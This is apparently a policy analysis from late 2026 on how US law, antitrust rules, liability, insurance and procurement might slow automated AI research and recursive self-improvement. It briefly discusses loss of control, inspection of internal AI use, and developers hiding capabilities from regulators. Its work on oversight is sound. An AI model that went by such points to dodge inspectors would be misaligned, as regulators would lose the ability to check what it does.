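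Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* notes that the enormous infrastructure behind frontier AI complicates any effort to monitor a slowdown. A large data centre is hard to hide, but it is much harder to tell from outside whether its chips are serving customers or running automated researchers. Inspectors would probably need access to the company's own records.

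### The antitrust dispute

Agreements of this kind also carry a legal risk. American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, because such agreements usually leave customers paying more for less. Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver so companies could hold safety talks. Altman said safety work does not need to wait for a waiver.

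On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026).

Public statements alone are fairly weak evidence of an agreement, because American courts generally require more than proof that rivals acted alike. The suspicion behind the lawsuit is still reasonable, since developers could save money on research by slowing down together even if AI posed no danger.

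The US Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, published antitrust experts' views in *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026). Most of the experts opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators on which kinds of cooperation the government did not intend to challenge. Such guidance might be enough to let companies share test results or inspection methods.

Guidance from regulators probably wouldn't be enough to protect an agreement to slow down, because it doesn't prevent customers from suing. An exemption passed by Congress could prevent such lawsuits, but it might also protect companies whose safety talks turned to prices or release dates. Congress could limit that danger by requiring officials to attend the talks and by excluding prices from the exemption. It could also avoid the problem by setting the pace of development by law, since companies then wouldn't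 need to agree with each other.

### What the proposed laws would change

Amodei has written that the policies Anthropic and other safety advocates had mostly pursued, such as transparency laws and export controls on chips, "are not enough". Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists automated AI research among the main risks, because it could increase the dangers of biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

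Automated research is hard to regulate by law because most of it happens before a company has anything to sell. A law that covers only released models could let a developer use an unreleased model to build the next one.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares three bills that would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes much further. Casar has also called for a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026).

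| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on automated research | Effect on the reward for haste |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Revised proposal, not law | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | A rushed model could be blocked |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Proposal, not law | Approval applies to the release of advanced models | Finishing first brings no sales until approval |
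| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Limits would reduce the gain from hurrying, and liability would raise its cost |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced in September, not law | A pause on advanced development and a ban on superintelligence and its "precursors" | Removes the legal prize for being first |
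| Casar's ban on RSI | A stated priority for the next Congress | A ban on AI that builds better AI | Removes the advantage of automating research first |

The MONITOR Act would reduce the commercial reward for finishing early, because a developer couldn't sell an advanced model until it had approval. But it could make internal use more attractive. A company waiting for approval would still have the model and the chips, and could use both for research. To prevent this, the regulator's power to block dangerous models would have to cover internal use.

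The SAFE AI Act addresses the problem more directly. Under it, evaluators inside a company could see how the company used AI in research, and a limit on capability growth would apply whether or not the company released anything. Developers would gain much less by hurrying if they all faced the same limit. Gan's calculation, in which a common pace greatly reduced the chance of catastrophe, assumes roughly this kind of rule. The regulator would still have to choose the right pace and measure capabilities that developers might try to hide.

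The SAFE AI Act's delay is a serious weakness. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. Even if that happened on the first day of the new Congress in January 2027, those measures would not apply until July 2028. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

The effect of a ban on recursive self-improvement would depend on how the ban defined it. The broadest definition would outlaw the coding assistants that every frontier developer already uses. Under the narrowest, a company could avoid the ban by having a person approve each step, even if that person had no time to understand what they were approving. A more useful rule might limit the share of research that AI can do without a qualified person checking it, but inspectors would have to measure that share.

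None of the bills had passed by 4 December, and any still pending when this Congress ends in early January will have to start again. Democrats will then control both houses. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), Transformer judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, but it would still need President Trump's signature. In September, Trump rejected the slowdown that the companies had proposed.

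### Liability and insurance

Liability makes carelessness less profitable while leaving companies to decide how to build AI. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This would help when a model satisfies its customers but harms someone else.

Damages deter a company from rushing a release only if they are large compared with the profit from rushing. Suppose releasing a model a month early would add $1 billion in profit and raise the chance of a serious accident by one percentage point. The company gains by waiting only if it would have to pay more than $100 billion after an accident.

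Actual payments have been much smaller. In August 2026 Anthropic paid $450 million as part of a settlement in *Bartz*, a copyright case brought by authors, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. That was about two and a half days of revenue at the company's third-quarter rate. The harm in that case was not comparable to an AI catastrophe, but the payment shows how easily a fast-growing developer can absorb a sum that would ruin most companies.

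Liability also applies only after the harm is done, and a company can't pay more than it is worth. Compulsory insurance would help with both problems by making developers pay for risk in advance. If a developer had to carry $50 billion of cover and its insurer put the yearly chance of a full claim at 1%, the premium would be at least $500 million a year. Halving the risk would save about $250 million a year, so the developer would save money by adopting any safety measure that achieved this for less.

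American nuclear power offers a precedent. Reactor operators must buy private insurance, and if an accident causes more damage than one operator's insurance covers, the others must help pay the compensation. This gives each operator a financial interest in the others' safety. The scheme also caps operators' total liability, so the public bears the risk of the worst accidents.

Insurance for AI would have the same limit, and the premiums would be harder to set. Insurers can estimate the cost of a data breach from past claims, but they have no record of catastrophes caused by AI that helped to design itself, so they would depend on the same evaluations that regulators need. If an insurer competed for business by asking fewer questions, its premiums might reward developers for merely looking safe.

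### Public money

Governments can also reward careful developers by buying from them. For example, a health service could pay more for a model that had passed an independent test for misleading advice. Developers would then have a reason to train models not to mislead patients, even though patients can't easily judge this.

Governments can use purchasing to punish caution as well as reward it. In the best-known use of government purchasing in this field, the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic for refusing its terms. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the refusal an attempt to "seize veto power" over military operations, according to SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure*. A government's preferences may also change after an election, and it has limited influence over a developer with many other customers, as Anthropic had.

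Public funding could do more for work that has few private buyers, although matching a frontier developer's spending would be very expensive. Evaluators and inspection methods cost much less than frontier models, and *Pacing the Frontier* asked governments to help develop them. Both would also make every other remedy more effective, since regulators, insurers and rivals all need to know what a developer is doing.

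Company charity is a poor substitute. Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, worth about $70 billion at the offering price, into a Public Benefit Fund. The fund could pay for a lot of useful work, but its shares give it no vote on Anthropic's decisions, and it becomes richer as the company grows.

### Would rules protect the leaders?

Safety rules can favour large companies because much of the cost of compliance is the same for everyone. A requirement that cost $100 million a year would take about 0.15% of Anthropic's revenue at its recent rate, but all the revenue of a start-up with $100 million in sales. Established developers might therefore welcome strict rules, and critics have already accused Anthropic of calling for a pause to protect its lead.

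Congress could apply the strictest rules only to companies that train the most capable models. These companies already spend billions of dollars on compute, so the rules would add little to the cost of competing with them. The type of rule also matters, because an expensive licence keeps new competitors out, while a limit on the most advanced capabilities lets them catch up with the leader. If a leading developer supports licences but opposes limits, critics have good reason to suspect that it is protecting its lead.

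A charter or an antitrust exemption does less to reassure outsiders, because charters leave power with a few founders and trustees, and an exemption would let the largest companies discuss the industry's future in private. Publishing the results of those discussions would help customers and smaller developers judge whether the companies were really discussing safety.

### What about developers abroad?

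American law could slow American developers while others continued. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and a new law halves their speed. A foreign rival moving at their previous speed would catch up in a year. After that, the most capable systems might come from a developer not bound by the law.

However, the rival might also slow down. Foreign developers that train their models on the outputs of stronger American models would have less to copy if those models improved more slowly. Export controls on chips could also hold them back. Neither effect is certain, since foreign developers could find better methods of their own, and a chip shortage would give them a strong reason to look.

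The lasting answer would be an international agreement, which is why the employees' letter asked for an international effort, but mistrust is a serious obstacle. Like the Huxiu commentary, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic called for a slowdown around the time of its share filing. A Chinese official who suspected commercial self-interest would want proof that American laboratories had slowed down.

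The United States could start providing that proof before any treaty by putting inspectors in its own laboratories and publishing what they find. It would give up some secrecy, and foreign developers might learn something useful. But if the American lead lasts only a year, inspectors who start work after negotiations end might be too late.
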